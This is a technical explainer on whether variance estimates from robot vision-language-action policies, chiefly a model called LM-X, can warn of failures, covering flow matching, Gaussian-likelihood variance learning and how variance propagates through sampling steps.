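# Uncertainty estimates from action models as signals of unreliable robot behaviour

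## What is an action model, and what would it mean for it to be unsure?

An action model, which roboticists usually call a policy, is a learned program that maps what a robot senses to the movements it should make next. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take in camera images, a written instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and output motor commands. Most output only these commands, but in 2025 and 2026 several research groups have tried to also get an estimate of how far off each command is likely to be, often as a variance. They hope this estimate will rise before the robot fails, for example by dropping an object.

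A two-armed robot at a table might be told to put a piece of bread in a basket. One of its grippers then has to reach the bread, close on it, lift it, carry it to the basket and let go.

### Copying a demonstrator, one second at a time

The robot learns this by imitation. A person steers the arms through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and a network then learns to produce the recorded command from the recorded images. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write this method, behavioural cloning, as a search for the policy π that maximises

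Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

over the recorded data. Here oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action the demonstrator took, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The sum has no term for whether the bread ends up in the basket. Nor does it have one for whether the training data contained anything like the present situation.

In practice, a policy predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation. As far as Lazzati and colleagues know, nearly every large robot policy of recent years works this way. At 30 actions per second, a chunk of 30 covers one second of motion. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per action, so the chunk contains 420 numbers.

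The robot carries out part or all of the chunk "open-loop", without consulting new images. It then takes a new observation and computes another chunk, which makes the control closed-loop overall. A robot that replans more often can react sooner when the bread slips, but it needs more calls to the network. *Reflex* (2026) puts the number of calls at about T/h for a task of T steps, if the robot executes h actions from each chunk. A 300-step task needs ten calls if the robot executes 30 actions at a time and thirty calls if it executes ten. One complete attempt at the task, successful or not, is called a rollout.

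Errors can still compound when the loop is closed. If the gripper arrives slightly to the left of where the demonstrators' grippers arrived, the next image differs slightly from the training images, and the next chunk may be slightly worse. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) identifies such compounding errors and unexpected changes in the scene as causes of erratic behaviour and failure.

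How does a network produce 420 coordinated numbers? Many recent VLAs use flow matching, which the model π₀ brought to VLA action generation, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recounts. Generation starts from pure random noise in the shape of a chunk and moves it, in small steps, until it is a usable movement. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and a random chunk ε and blends them:

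A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The flow time τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The direction from noise to demonstration is A − ε, and the network learns to predict this "velocity" from the blend, the images and the instruction. When the robot is running there is no demonstration to aim at, so the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity v in Euler steps of size δ:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δv

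Suppose one of the 420 numbers is a gripper height, with a demonstrated value of 0.3 and a starting noise value of 1.1. The right velocity is −0.8, so ten steps of size 0.1 each subtract 0.08 until the number reaches 0.3. (Ten steps is the default in π₀.₅, the successor to π₀.) Starting from different noise can lead to a different chunk, which lets a policy learn two ways of picking up the bread without averaging them into a motion between the two.

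### A command for every input

This procedure always produces a chunk. Even when the image shows an empty table, the network outputs 420 numbers after ten Euler steps, and the arm moves.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran six trained models, each in 200 starting scenes of a simulated kitchen from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for such policies, with the instruction left empty. All six moved the arm in every episode. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks, which nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the model. They also gave two versions of GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's VLA, instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot again moved in every episode, and it completed some real task in 61% of episodes with one version and 73% with the other.

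Jang and colleagues attribute this to training data that contains no examples of the robot holding back. Behavioural cloning pairs every training input with a demonstrated action, and some data pipelines even delete the moments when the robot stands still.

Robots' movements also show no sign of trouble when the scene changes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm went to the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the target and another object. Five of six VLAs then closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old location, and π₀.₅ reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes. Yet the attention linked to the object's name inside π₀.₅ did follow the object to its new place, so the network contained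 some of the relevant information, but that information did not determine the command. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect uncertainty from a model's internals, although attention to the right object is far from being a signal that the reach is wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) states that these policies have no built-in measure of uncertainty and tend to carry out erratic actions confidently in situations unlike their training data. "Confidently" can only describe how the motion looks here, since an ordinary VLA has no confidence value to inspect.

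### Two sources of spread

Such a model can be unsure in two quite different ways, and a robot should respond differently to each.

Suppose half the demonstrators gripped the bread from the side and half from above. The data would contain both grips, and another thousand demonstrations would not help predict which one comes next. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It need not signal trouble, because either grip works. Römer, Kobras and colleagues use similar examples, such as grasping from the side or from above and passing an obstacle on the left or the right, to argue that the variance of a policy's sampled actions is by itself a weak indicator of whether the policy is about to fail. It is less clear how much of this spread a trained policy reproduces. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies using diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and found no significant tendency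 to split between distinct alternatives.

Now suppose someone swaps the basket for one with a tall handle across the top, which no demonstrator used. There may be one obviously right way to lower the bread past the handle, but the model has had no chance to learn it. Uncertainty caused by this lack of training data is called epistemic uncertainty, and fifty demonstrations with the new basket would probably remove most of it. Inputs unlike the training data, such as this basket, are called out-of-distribution.

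There is an exact way to separate the two, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues take as their starting point. Imagine many copies of the policy, all trained on the same data but with different parameters θ, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then, for an action a and an observation o,

H[p(a | o)] = E_θ[ H[p(a | o, θ)] ] + I(a; θ | o)

The left side is the total uncertainty of the pooled predictions. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average spread within each copy's predictions. The last term, the mutual information between action and parameters, is the epistemic part and measures how much the copies disagree. With the two grips, every copy puts half its probability on each, so the aleatoric part is one bit (a coin toss) and the epistemic part is zero. With the strange basket, each copy might put nearly all its probability on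 one release point, but that point might differ between copies. The aleatoric part is then small and the epistemic part large.

When an action model is a single network with a single variance output, there are no other copies whose predictions can be compared with its own, and this affects any use of its variance.

### Hesitation, oscillation and the start of a failure

People often hesitate when they are unsure. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) notes that people use hesitation to negotiate right-of-way, communicate uncertainty and soften a commitment, among other things. It also describes earlier work on robots designed to hesitate so that onlookers can infer how certain the system is. An ordinary VLA is not designed to signal doubt this way, so its hesitation means only a delay or stall before the robot commits to a movement, for instance when the gripper hovers over the bread without closing. *Exploiting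 Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a persistent form in which a robot near a state that demands precision can keep making small, repetitive movements without making progress.

Oscillation is repeated back-and-forth motion between competing poses or commands. *The Irrational Machine* (2025), which deals with robots choosing between routes, adds the condition that the choice flips because something inside the controller drifts while the world stays the same. If someone keeps moving the target object, changing direction is correct. Action chunks can cause such flips because each replan can start from fresh noise. A policy with two equally good grips may move toward one and, a second later, toward the other.

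Neither behaviour is a failure in itself. A gripper that wavers and then closes on the bread has still picked it up. Judging whether a warning came before a failure requires a rule for when the failure began, and researchers use different rules.

*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines failure onset as the earliest deviation from which the robot never gets back on course to complete the task, so a fumbled grasp followed by a successful retry does not count. If the robot keeps trying without progress, onset is when a time limit runs out. In one of the paper's recordings, a gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looks normal, and the resulting spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) instead marks the earliest observable failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong placement. *FailPatch* (2026) uses the earliest visible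 mistake or wrong commitment, and locates it only to the nearest 50-step action chunk.

The choice of when the failure began can decide whether an alarm counts as a warning. In the recording of the spill, an alarm at 15.0 seconds would come 1.3 seconds too late if the failure began when the gripper opened, but 1.4 seconds early if it began when the spill came into view. Lead time, the gap between the first alarm and the start of the failure, therefore depends on this choice. All these rules also rely on hindsight, because nobody watching at 13.7 seconds could have been sure that the robot would not recover.

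### LM-X

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built *LM-X*, a VLA with a variance output inside the part of the network that generates actions. It has about 6 billion parameters and was trained on more than 20,000 hours of real-robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed rollouts by other policies. With each 30-action chunk, LM-X outputs an estimate of progress toward completing the task, a longer chunk that extends to the next meaningful event (in the team's example of placing bread in a basket, this could be the gripper closing on the bread), and the variance of the action. The failed rollouts trained only the progress output, while the action-generating part stayed frozen, so the variance output did not learn about failure directly from failed attempts. Lou and colleagues report that the variance rises while the gripper hesitates or oscillates, and that it increases suddenly before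 failures begin, by about a second and a half on average. In these tests, the variance did not affect the robot's movements. The team cautions that the variance estimates the size of the model's error in a given situation without isolating epistemic uncertainty, and that a low value does not guarantee that an unfamiliar situation is safe.

A variance like this works as a warning only if it meets three conditions. Commands with a high variance must be less accurate than commands with a low one. The variance must rise more when the robot behaves badly, as when the gripper dithers or is about to miss, than when there are two good ways to pick up the bread. It must also rise early enough for a person or a safety system to stop the arm while the bread is still in the gripper.

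## How does a network learn to predict the size of its own error?

A network can learn to estimate its own error without error labels if it outputs two numbers for each command, a best guess μ and a variance σ². The training recordings contain no such labels, and nobody could write them in advance because the errors depend on the trained network. Statisticians call this kind of model heteroscedastic because its variance depends on the input. LM-X applies the method to flow-matching velocities, where the variance also reflects something other than the model's mistakes.

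### One loss for two outputs

Suppose a recording puts the gripper at a height of y centimetres, and treat y as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Training adjusts the network to make the recorded heights as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Leaving out a constant, it is

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

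Ordinary regression minimises the squared error (y − μ)² alone. Here the variance divides the squared error, so the network could shrink that term to almost nothing by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The log term discourages this because it grows with the variance. A tiny variance lowers the log term but magnifies every squared error.

The best variance lies in between, and a little calculus finds it. Take all the training examples that look alike to the network, and let E be its average squared error on them. Their average loss is E/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², and the slope of this with respect to σ² is

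(σ² − E) / (2σ⁴)

The slope is negative when σ² is less than E and positive when σ² is greater, so the loss is lowest at σ² = E. To minimise the loss, the network has to output its own expected squared error.

The network can predict the typical size of its remaining error but not the direction, so it cannot use this knowledge to correct its guess. If the image had revealed that the guess would be 2 cm too high, training would have lowered the guess.

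Suppose the guess is off by 1 cm, up or down, when the gripper approaches the bread, and by 3 cm when it lowers the bread into the basket. The squared errors are 1 and 9, and the loss depends on the predicted variance as follows.

| Predicted variance (cm²) | Loss when the error is 1 cm | Loss when the error is 3 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 17.31 |
| 1 | **0.50** | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
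| 9 | 1.15 | **1.60** |
| 100 | 2.31 | 2.35 |

If both situations are equally common, a network that predicts a variance of 1 for the approach and 9 for the basket has an average loss of 1.05. The best single variance for both is 5, which gives an average loss of 1.30. The network learns to tell the two situations apart only because doing so lowers the loss.

### Error bars for laser data and depth images

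Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, derived the method from maximum likelihood and tested it first on computer-generated data whose noise varied with the input, then on laser recordings from a forecasting competition. The only noise in the laser system was rounding error of a known size, so the error bars showed where the model fitted badly rather than where the data were noisy.

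This follows from the minimum at σ² = E, because the expected squared error has two parts:

E = (spread of y around its true mean) + (distance from μ to the true mean)²

The network's error estimate combines the spread of the data with the distance between the network's prediction and the data's average for a given input. That distance comes from the model's own misfit rather than from the data, and the network cannot output the two separately.

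σ² settles at the expected squared error even if the errors do not follow a bell curve. This holds, for example, when half the demonstrators grip the bread from the side and half from above, although a single bell curve describes two grips poorly. Bishop and Qazaz treat Nix and Weigend's method as the simplest case of mixture density networks, which can describe the data with several bell curves at once.

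Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the idea to large image networks, for instance to estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. They expect such a network to predict low uncertainty for a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines and very high uncertainty for a blank wall. Their network, like LM-X, outputs log σ² instead of σ², which avoids dividing by zero and keeps the variance positive whatever number the network produces.

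Kendall and Gal call the learned variance aleatoric and stress that a single network trained this way does not capture epistemic uncertainty. To include it, they ran their network many times with random parts switched off, measured how much its predictions differed, and added this to the average predicted variance.

The error bars in the laser data did reflect a shortcoming of the model, because the misfit occurred in situations that were common in the training data. In such situations, the loss compares σ² with actual errors, including those caused by misfit. The strange basket with the tall handle never appeared in training, so no recorded error corrected the variance the network predicts for it. That variance may be high or low.

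Some researchers have therefore set the variance in other ways. Limoyo, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Uncertainty for Robust Generative Latent Dynamics*, trained a model to compress and reconstruct camera images, and increased the variance of an image's measurements when the reconstruction was poor. Their variance reflects how unfamiliar an image is, unlike a variance learned through the likelihood, which reflects the size of training errors on similar images.

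### When a large variance stops the mean from improving

Researchers already knew that the Gaussian loss can produce variances that are too small. For example, a network that has memorised its training data makes almost no errors on it, so it learns to predict almost no error. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that the loss can also make the network's best guess less accurate.

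The cause is the division by σ². During training, the computer moves μ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is

(μ − y) / σ²

With ordinary squared error, the slope would be just μ − y, so an error of 3 cm would push the guess thirty times as hard as an error of 0.1 cm. Now suppose the network has learned to predict its squared errors correctly, so that the variances are 9 and 0.01. The 3 cm error then has a slope of 3/9, or one third, and the 0.1 cm error has a slope of 0.1/0.01, or 10, so the small error pushes the guess thirty times as hard as the large one.

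Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a task that should be easy, fitting a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of only 0.01. With squared error, the network fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss it still missed part of the curve after ten million. It had started with a straight line and a variance large enough to account for its errors, which is fairly stable because errors above and below the line cancel out. Once the network had fitted one stretch of the curve, the variance there shrank, and that stretch came to dominate training. In effect, training sampled the badly fitted stretch about a hundred times less often than it should have.

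This weighting can help or harm learning, depending on why the error is large. Nix and Weigend found that this weighted-regression effect improved predictions on new data. Kendall and Gal likewise welcomed it as "learned loss attenuation", because a network that assigns a high variance to wrongly labelled examples will learn less from them. But difficult examples can also have large errors, and the loss does not distinguish them from noisy ones. In a simulated task about sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples to which the network had assigned high variance were the most important ones, in which objects interacted in non-trivial ways.

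The same thing could easily happen when a robot makes contact with an object. If the network predicts a high variance for the grasp early in training, it may never learn to grasp well. The high variance would then correctly indicate a weakness that the loss had helped to create.

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β). The computer treats this factor as a fixed number, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The slope for the guess becomes

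(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

At β = 0 this is the original loss, and at β = 1 the guess learns as it would with squared error. At β = 0.5 the error is divided by σ, so the errors of 3 cm and 0.1 cm above both give a slope of 1. For any β, the best variance for a given guess is still the expected squared error.

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, where the network had to predict how the object would move, this reduced the typical error from 0.00163 to 0.00096. On the sliding task, the error fell to a third. However, β = 0.5 was sometimes less accurate than plain squared error. Across twelve standard regression datasets, plain squared error was among the most accurate methods on all twelve, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the original loss.

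### The same loss applied to velocities

In flow matching, the training target is the velocity u = A − ε, which leads from random noise ε to a demonstrated chunk A, and the network has to predict it from a blend of the two. Lou and colleagues have LM-X predict a mean velocity v̄ and a log variance ρ for each number in the chunk, and train both by minimising the average of

½ e^(−ρ) (v̄ − u)² + ½ρ

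This is the Gaussian loss from above, with ρ in place of log σ² and the velocity in place of the gripper height. The two outputs share every layer of the network except the last, so LM-X can predict the variance from all the information it uses to choose the movement.

The printed loss has no β factor, so LM-X could suffer from the fault that Seitzer and colleagues found. One of Lou and colleagues' preliminary experiments gives some reassurance. Using a smaller training set of simulated tasks, they compared a policy trained with ordinary flow matching to one that differed only in having a variance output and the loss that goes with it. Over five test tasks with 50 attempts each, the policy with the variance output succeeded in 65.2% of attempts and the ordinary one in 63.6%, a difference of four successes in 250. The policy with the variance output was better at lifting a pot (94% against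 84%) and slightly worse at ranking blocks by colour and hitting a block with a hammer. With one training run per version, small effects in either direction could easily be due to chance, but the new loss clearly did not severely reduce the policy's success rate.

### The variance of a perfect model

The velocity u differs from the gripper height because the computer draws fresh noise each time it uses a demonstration, and many combinations of action and noise can produce the same blend. The network receives the blend but cannot determine which combination produced it. Its best prediction is the average velocity over all of those combinations, and even a perfect prediction of that average will usually differ from the u used as the training target.

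The size of this miss is easy to calculate for a single number. Let a be the demonstrated action, x = τa + (1 − τ)ε the blend, and u = a − ε the target. Solving the blend for ε and substituting gives

u = (a − x) / (1 − τ)

The network knows x and τ, so its only doubt is about a. Suppose that demonstrators in this situation produce actions with variance s², that the noise has variance 1, and that both follow bell curves. Bayes' rule gives the variance of a that remains once x is known:

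s²(1 − τ)² / (τ²s² + (1 − τ)²)

Dividing by (1 − τ)² turns this into the variance of the target:

Var(u | x) = s² / (τ²s² + (1 − τ)²)

If all demonstrators do exactly the same thing, s is zero and the target has zero variance at every flow time before the end. Otherwise, the variance depends on how much the demonstrators differ and how far generation has progressed.

| Flow time τ | Target variance, s = 0.1 | Target variance, s = 0.5 |
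|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.147 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.552 | 1.18 |

The variance grows at first because the velocity is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. At τ = 0.75, a quarter of the time is left, so the velocity has four times the standard deviation of the action a and sixteen times its variance. The next section explains how the variance passes through the Euler steps, which determines how much of this increase reaches the finished action.

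The formula holds for bell curves, but the variance changes a little differently when there are two distinct grips. Suppose the grips correspond to actions of −0.5 and 0.5. At τ = 0 the variance of the target is 0.25, as in the right-hand column, because the blend is pure noise and contains no information about the grip. By τ = 0.9 a typical blend is so close to one grip that the other is very unlikely, and the variance is almost zero.

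With the Gaussian loss, a perfect model would learn to output these variances. For s = 0.1 at τ = 0.5, it would output 0.040. A network would output the same number if all demonstrators acted identically and its mean velocity were typically off by 0.2, since 0.2² is 0.04. A reader therefore cannot tell from the variance alone whether the policy has learned everything there is to learn or makes errors that better training could remove.

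The growing variance also affects how the network learns the mean. For s = 0.1, the plain loss weights a squared velocity error at τ = 0 about fifteen times as heavily as an equal one at τ = 0.75. Setting β = 1 would remove this imbalance.

### Subtracting the spread

Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, deal with this problem in UA-Flow, a method they developed mainly for generating images. They want a variance that measures only the gap between the network's mean velocity v̄ and the true average velocity, here written v*. For a perfect model this gap is zero. The ideal loss would therefore be

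(v̄ − v*)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where log σ is the same as ½ log σ². Nobody can compute v* exactly, so training has to use the individual targets u. Averaged over all the combinations behind a given blend, the two squared errors are related by

average of (v̄ − u)² = (v̄ − v*)² + Var(u | x)

Ordinary flow matching can ignore the last term, because no change to the network affects it. In the Gaussian loss, σ² divides it, and σ² is an output of the network. Leaving the term in place therefore changes which variance is best. UA-Flow cancels it by adding a correction to the squared error:

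[(v̄ − u)² + v̂² − u²] / (2σ²) + log σ

Here v̂ is an estimate of v*. If the estimate is exact, the correction v̂² − u² averages to −Var(u | x), and a perfect model's variance drops to zero. LM-X's printed loss does not include this correction. UA-Flow also uses β-NLL, with β = 1.

To obtain v̂, the computer calculates how likely each training example in the current batch was to have produced the blend, then averages the examples' velocities using these likelihoods as weights. Larger batches give better estimates. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman compared the estimate with a reference computed from 65,536 images. In the first tenth of the generation, a batch of 2 recovered 17% of the correction and a batch of 1,024 recovered 78%. The correction was large at this stage, reducing the average predicted variance from 0.652 to 0.310.

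The reference correction fell from 0.579 in the first tenth to 0.0146 in the second, and later to less than a millionth. This seems odd because the table above shows the variance of the target increasing with τ. The correction probably shrinks because each compressed image consists of about four thousand numbers, so once a blend contains a little of the image, only one of the candidates fits it. The weighted average then consists of that one image, and the estimated spread is zero. Other images outside the dataset might have fitted the blend just as well. If so, UA-Flow removes the spread at the start of the generation but leaves some of it afterwards.

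The estimate would be even harder to make from robot data. It depends on how much demonstrators' actions would vary in the same situation, but a training batch will rarely contain two demonstrations with the same camera image. For any one image, the batch usually shows only one grip, even when others were possible. Using UA-Flow's correction in a policy like LM-X would probably require some way of pooling similar situations.

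The correction made little difference to sorting images by quality. When Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman discarded the most uncertain half of their generated images, a standard measure of the distance to real images (lower is better) improved by 2.36 points with the correction and by 2.21 without it. The correction mattered more when they used the variance to decide, at each step, how strongly the generation should follow the requested category. With the correction, this method scored 4.30, better than the 4.48 of the best fixed strength. Without it, the method scored 4.67, worse than the 4.53 of the best fixed strength for that network.

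An alarm on a robot resembles the sorting task, since it only has to rank risky moments above safe ones. But the result for images may overstate how well this would work on robots. Every image starts from pure noise, so the uncorrected spread may add a similar amount to most of them and leave their order intact. For a robot, the spread is small while the arm crosses an empty table and larger where the demonstrators chose different grips, so it could change the order.

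### What LM-X's variance contains

The printed loss implies that LM-X's variance includes legitimate variety in the demonstrations as well as the model's own error. This is an inference, and the formula does not show how large each share is in the trained model. Lou and colleagues describe the loss as estimating the "conditional residual scale", which is consistent with the inference because a residual is the difference between the target and the predicted mean, whatever its cause.

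One reason the paper gives for adding the variance output is that the diversity of actions produced from different starting noise cannot, on its own, separate "valid behavioral multimodality from locally unpredictable control", meaning several good options from poor control. The learned variance cannot fully separate them either, which weakens this reason.

This could matter for the timing of a grasp, for example. Suppose half the demonstrators had already closed the gripper at a certain point above the bread, and the other half closed it a moment later. If 0 stands for open and 1 for closed, the recorded commands at that point have a variance of 0.25. A perfect policy would have to predict that variance at the start of its generation, even though closing the gripper at either time might pick up the bread equally well.

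## How does variance add up over the steps that produce an action?

LM-X predicts a variance for the velocity at each Euler step, but a monitor needs the variance of the finished command. LM-X computes this with the same rule as UA-Flow, which starts from zero and, at each step, adjusts the accumulated variance and adds that step's contribution. The rule assumes that the error at each step is unrelated to earlier errors, so the final variance depends on how many steps the sampler takes and can be far too small.

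### One step of the rule

An Euler step replaces a number x by x + δv, where v is the predicted velocity and δ the step size. If both x and v are uncertain, the variance of the result is

Var(x + δv) = Var(x) + δ² Var(v) + 2δ Cov(x, v)

This holds for any two random quantities. Both systems use the network's predicted variance σ² for Var(v). With ten steps, δ² is 0.01, so a velocity variance of 0.04 adds 0.0004 to the total.

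The covariance term is there because the velocity depends on x. Suppose earlier errors have left a gripper height 0.1 too high. The network sees the height in its input and will usually predict a lower velocity, which removes part of the error. Let J be the slope of this response, meaning the change in predicted velocity when x rises by one unit. If the response is roughly a straight line, Cov(x, v) is J times Var(x). Writing q for the running variance, the rule becomes

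new q = (1 + 2δJ) q + δ²σ²

A negative J shrinks the existing uncertainty and a positive J increases it. Flow matching mostly shrinks it, because the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the finished actions in any one situation usually lie much closer together.

The starting value of q is zero because the starting noise is known exactly. Lou and colleagues chose this so that the total would exclude differences between actions generated from different noise, such as a grip from the side and a grip from above. Variety in the demonstrations still adds to the total through σ², as the formula for a perfect model showed.

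### Four steps, worked through

The gripper height can serve again as a one-number example, with a perfect network and demonstrators whose actions follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The formula for a perfect model already gives the velocity variance in this case, and the same calculation gives the slope

J = (τs² − (1 − τ)) / (τ²s² + (1 − τ)²)

For s = 0.1 and four steps of size 0.25, the rule runs as follows.

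| Flow time τ | Velocity variance σ² | Slope J | Multiplier 1 + 2δJ | Kept from before | Added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | −1.33 | 0.34 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | −1.96 | 0.02 | 0.0000 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.75 | 0.147 | −3.56 | −0.78 | −0.0020 | 0.0092 | 0.0072 |

Early errors hardly matter here, because later steps remove nearly all of them. The last step adds more variance than the finished action has in total. So the growth of the velocity variance towards the end of generation does reach the finished action, although multiplying by the squared step size makes it much smaller.

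The demonstrators' actions have a variance of 0.01, and the rule gives 0.0072. For s = 0.2, the true variance is 0.04, and the rule gives 0.026. Both estimates are about a third too low, but they have the right order of magnitude and the right ranking.

The multiplier of −0.78 cannot be right, because it would make the existing variance negative. The exact multiplier is (1 + δJ)² = 1 + 2δJ + δ²J², and the rule omits the last term. That term belongs to Var(v), since an uncertain x makes the mean velocity uncertain too, but UA-Flow and LM-X keep only σ² there. With the term included, the four steps would give 0.0092.

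In this example, the multiplier can turn negative once the step size exceeds roughly s. Ten steps are barely enough for s = 0.1, and too few for movements that the demonstrators performed more consistently (s < 0.1).

In an extreme case, the rule can return zero variance even though the network is wrong. Suppose all demonstrators do exactly the same thing, and the network's velocity is always off by a typical amount e but has the slope of a perfect network, −1/(1 − τ). The multiplier is then 0 at the second-to-last step and −1 at the last, so the last step subtracts exactly as much variance as it adds. This happens for any e and any number of steps above one. A real network will not have precisely this slope, but a policy trained on very uniform demonstrations could come close.

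Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman estimated the missing term by sampling to check whether it mattered for their images. It was small compared with σ², and adding it barely changed how well the variance separated good images from bad. This result is reassuring for their model, but less so for a policy that generates a precise grasp in a handful of steps.

### More steps, smaller total

In the example, a finer sampler gives a less accurate variance, even though it follows the velocity field more accurately.

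| Euler steps | Total for s = 0.1 (true value 0.01) | Total for s = 0.2 (true value 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | 0.0072 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.0055 | 0.016 |

A single step gives exactly the right variance, but a one-step sampler is useless for other reasons: it always outputs the average of the demonstrated actions, which for two grips is a motion between them. With a large number of steps T, the total approaches

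(s² + πs(1 + s²)/4) / T

For s = 0.1 and 100 steps, this is about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the true variance.

The two columns shrink by different factors, so an alarm can't correct for the shrinkage simply by using a lower threshold. The true variance for s = 0.2 is four times that for s = 0.1, but the ratio between the totals falls to 2.8 at ten steps and approaches 2.3 as T grows. The ranking stays the same in this example, but the totals distinguish less clearly between a consistent movement and a varied one.

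### From one number to 420

A chunk of 420 numbers has 420 velocities, and each may depend on all 420 numbers, so the slope J becomes a table of 176,400 slopes, called the Jacobian. The rule needs only the 420 slopes on the diagonal, which describe how each number's velocity changes with that number.

Computing the whole table at every step would be slow, but standard software can compute how all the velocities respond when all the numbers move at once in a chosen direction, without building the table. Hutchinson's estimator uses this to find the diagonal. It moves each number up or down by one standard deviation, at random with equal probability, and multiplies each velocity's response by the movement of its own number. In this product, a number's effect on its own velocity has the same sign whichever way the number moved. The effects of the other numbers are positive as often as negative,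 so they cancel on average.

For example, suppose there are only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first velocity changes by −1 per unit of its own number and by 0.5 per unit of the other. For the second velocity, these slopes are −2 and 0.3. If the coin moves both numbers up, the velocities change by −0.5 and −1.7. If it moves the first up and the second down, they change by −1.5 and 2.3, and multiplying each change by the direction of its own number gives −1.5 and −2.3. The averages over the two cases are −1 and −2, which are the diagonal slopes.

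With 420 numbers, a single round of coin tosses leaves 419 unwanted effects in each estimate. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman still found that one, two, four or eight rounds gave nearly identical results when they discarded the most uncertain images. Leaving out the covariance term gave clearly worse results. Their score for an image averaged the most uncertain tenth of several thousand numbers, which evens out much of the noise from the coin tosses. LM-X also computes its uncertainty level U_t by averaging, over the action dimensions that matter for the task. It can do this for each arm separately, so an operator can tell which arm the uncertainty comes from. A robot's chunk has far fewer numbers to average than an image does, so a single round might be noisier there.

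### Errors that belong together

The rule keeps one variance for each number and does not record which errors are correlated. This matters most for policies that output displacements. Suppose a chunk consists of 16 small movements, each with an error of about 1 mm. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the gripper ends up about 4 mm off, but if they all point the same way, it ends up 16 mm off. The average variance is 1 mm² in both cases.

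For this reason, when *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies its own method to manipulation tasks, it scores a chunk by the variance of the chunk's summed movements. Computing this variance requires the covariances between all the numbers in the chunk, which UA-Flow and LM-X discard at every step.

Discarding them also changes the variance that the rule carries from one step to the next. If the errors in two neighbouring actions are correlated, and the network adjusts each action in response to the other, then part of the shrinking or stretching of the variance comes from the off-diagonal slopes, which the rule leaves out.

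An experiment by Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman gives an idea of how much information these shortcuts lose. Instead of applying the rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, they drew a random velocity from the predicted mean and variance at each step, generated several images this way, and measured how much the images differed. The correlation between uncertainty and an image's distance from real images rose from 0.24 to 0.35, so the predicted velocity variances had contained useful information that the rule lost. This method requires generating every image several times, though, which the rule was meant to avoid.

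### Why the variance collapses

Even with a perfect record of the covariances within a chunk, the total variance would shrink as the steps get finer, because the missing correlations are those between one step and the next.

Suppose a network's velocity is 0.2 too high throughout the generation, and the slope J is zero, so nothing corrects the error. The finished number is 0.2 too high whether the sampler takes four steps or a hundred. If the network correctly predicts a velocity variance of 0.04, the rule adds 0.04/T² at each of T steps, for a total of 0.04/T. At 100 steps the total is 0.0004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.02, a tenth of the actual error.

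The rule makes this mistake because it adds variances, which is correct only when the errors at different steps are unrelated. Unrelated errors would sometimes raise the number and sometimes lower it, so over many small steps they would nearly cancel. But a network's errors at neighbouring steps are related, because smaller steps make the sampler evaluate the same network at inputs that are closer together, where the network tends to make the same error.

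Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that this shrinkage is general. Let L be the largest factor by which a difference between two states can translate into a difference in their velocities, and let σ²max be the largest velocity variance, summed over all the numbers in the chunk. If both are finite, then after T steps

total variance ≤ e^(2L) σ²max / T

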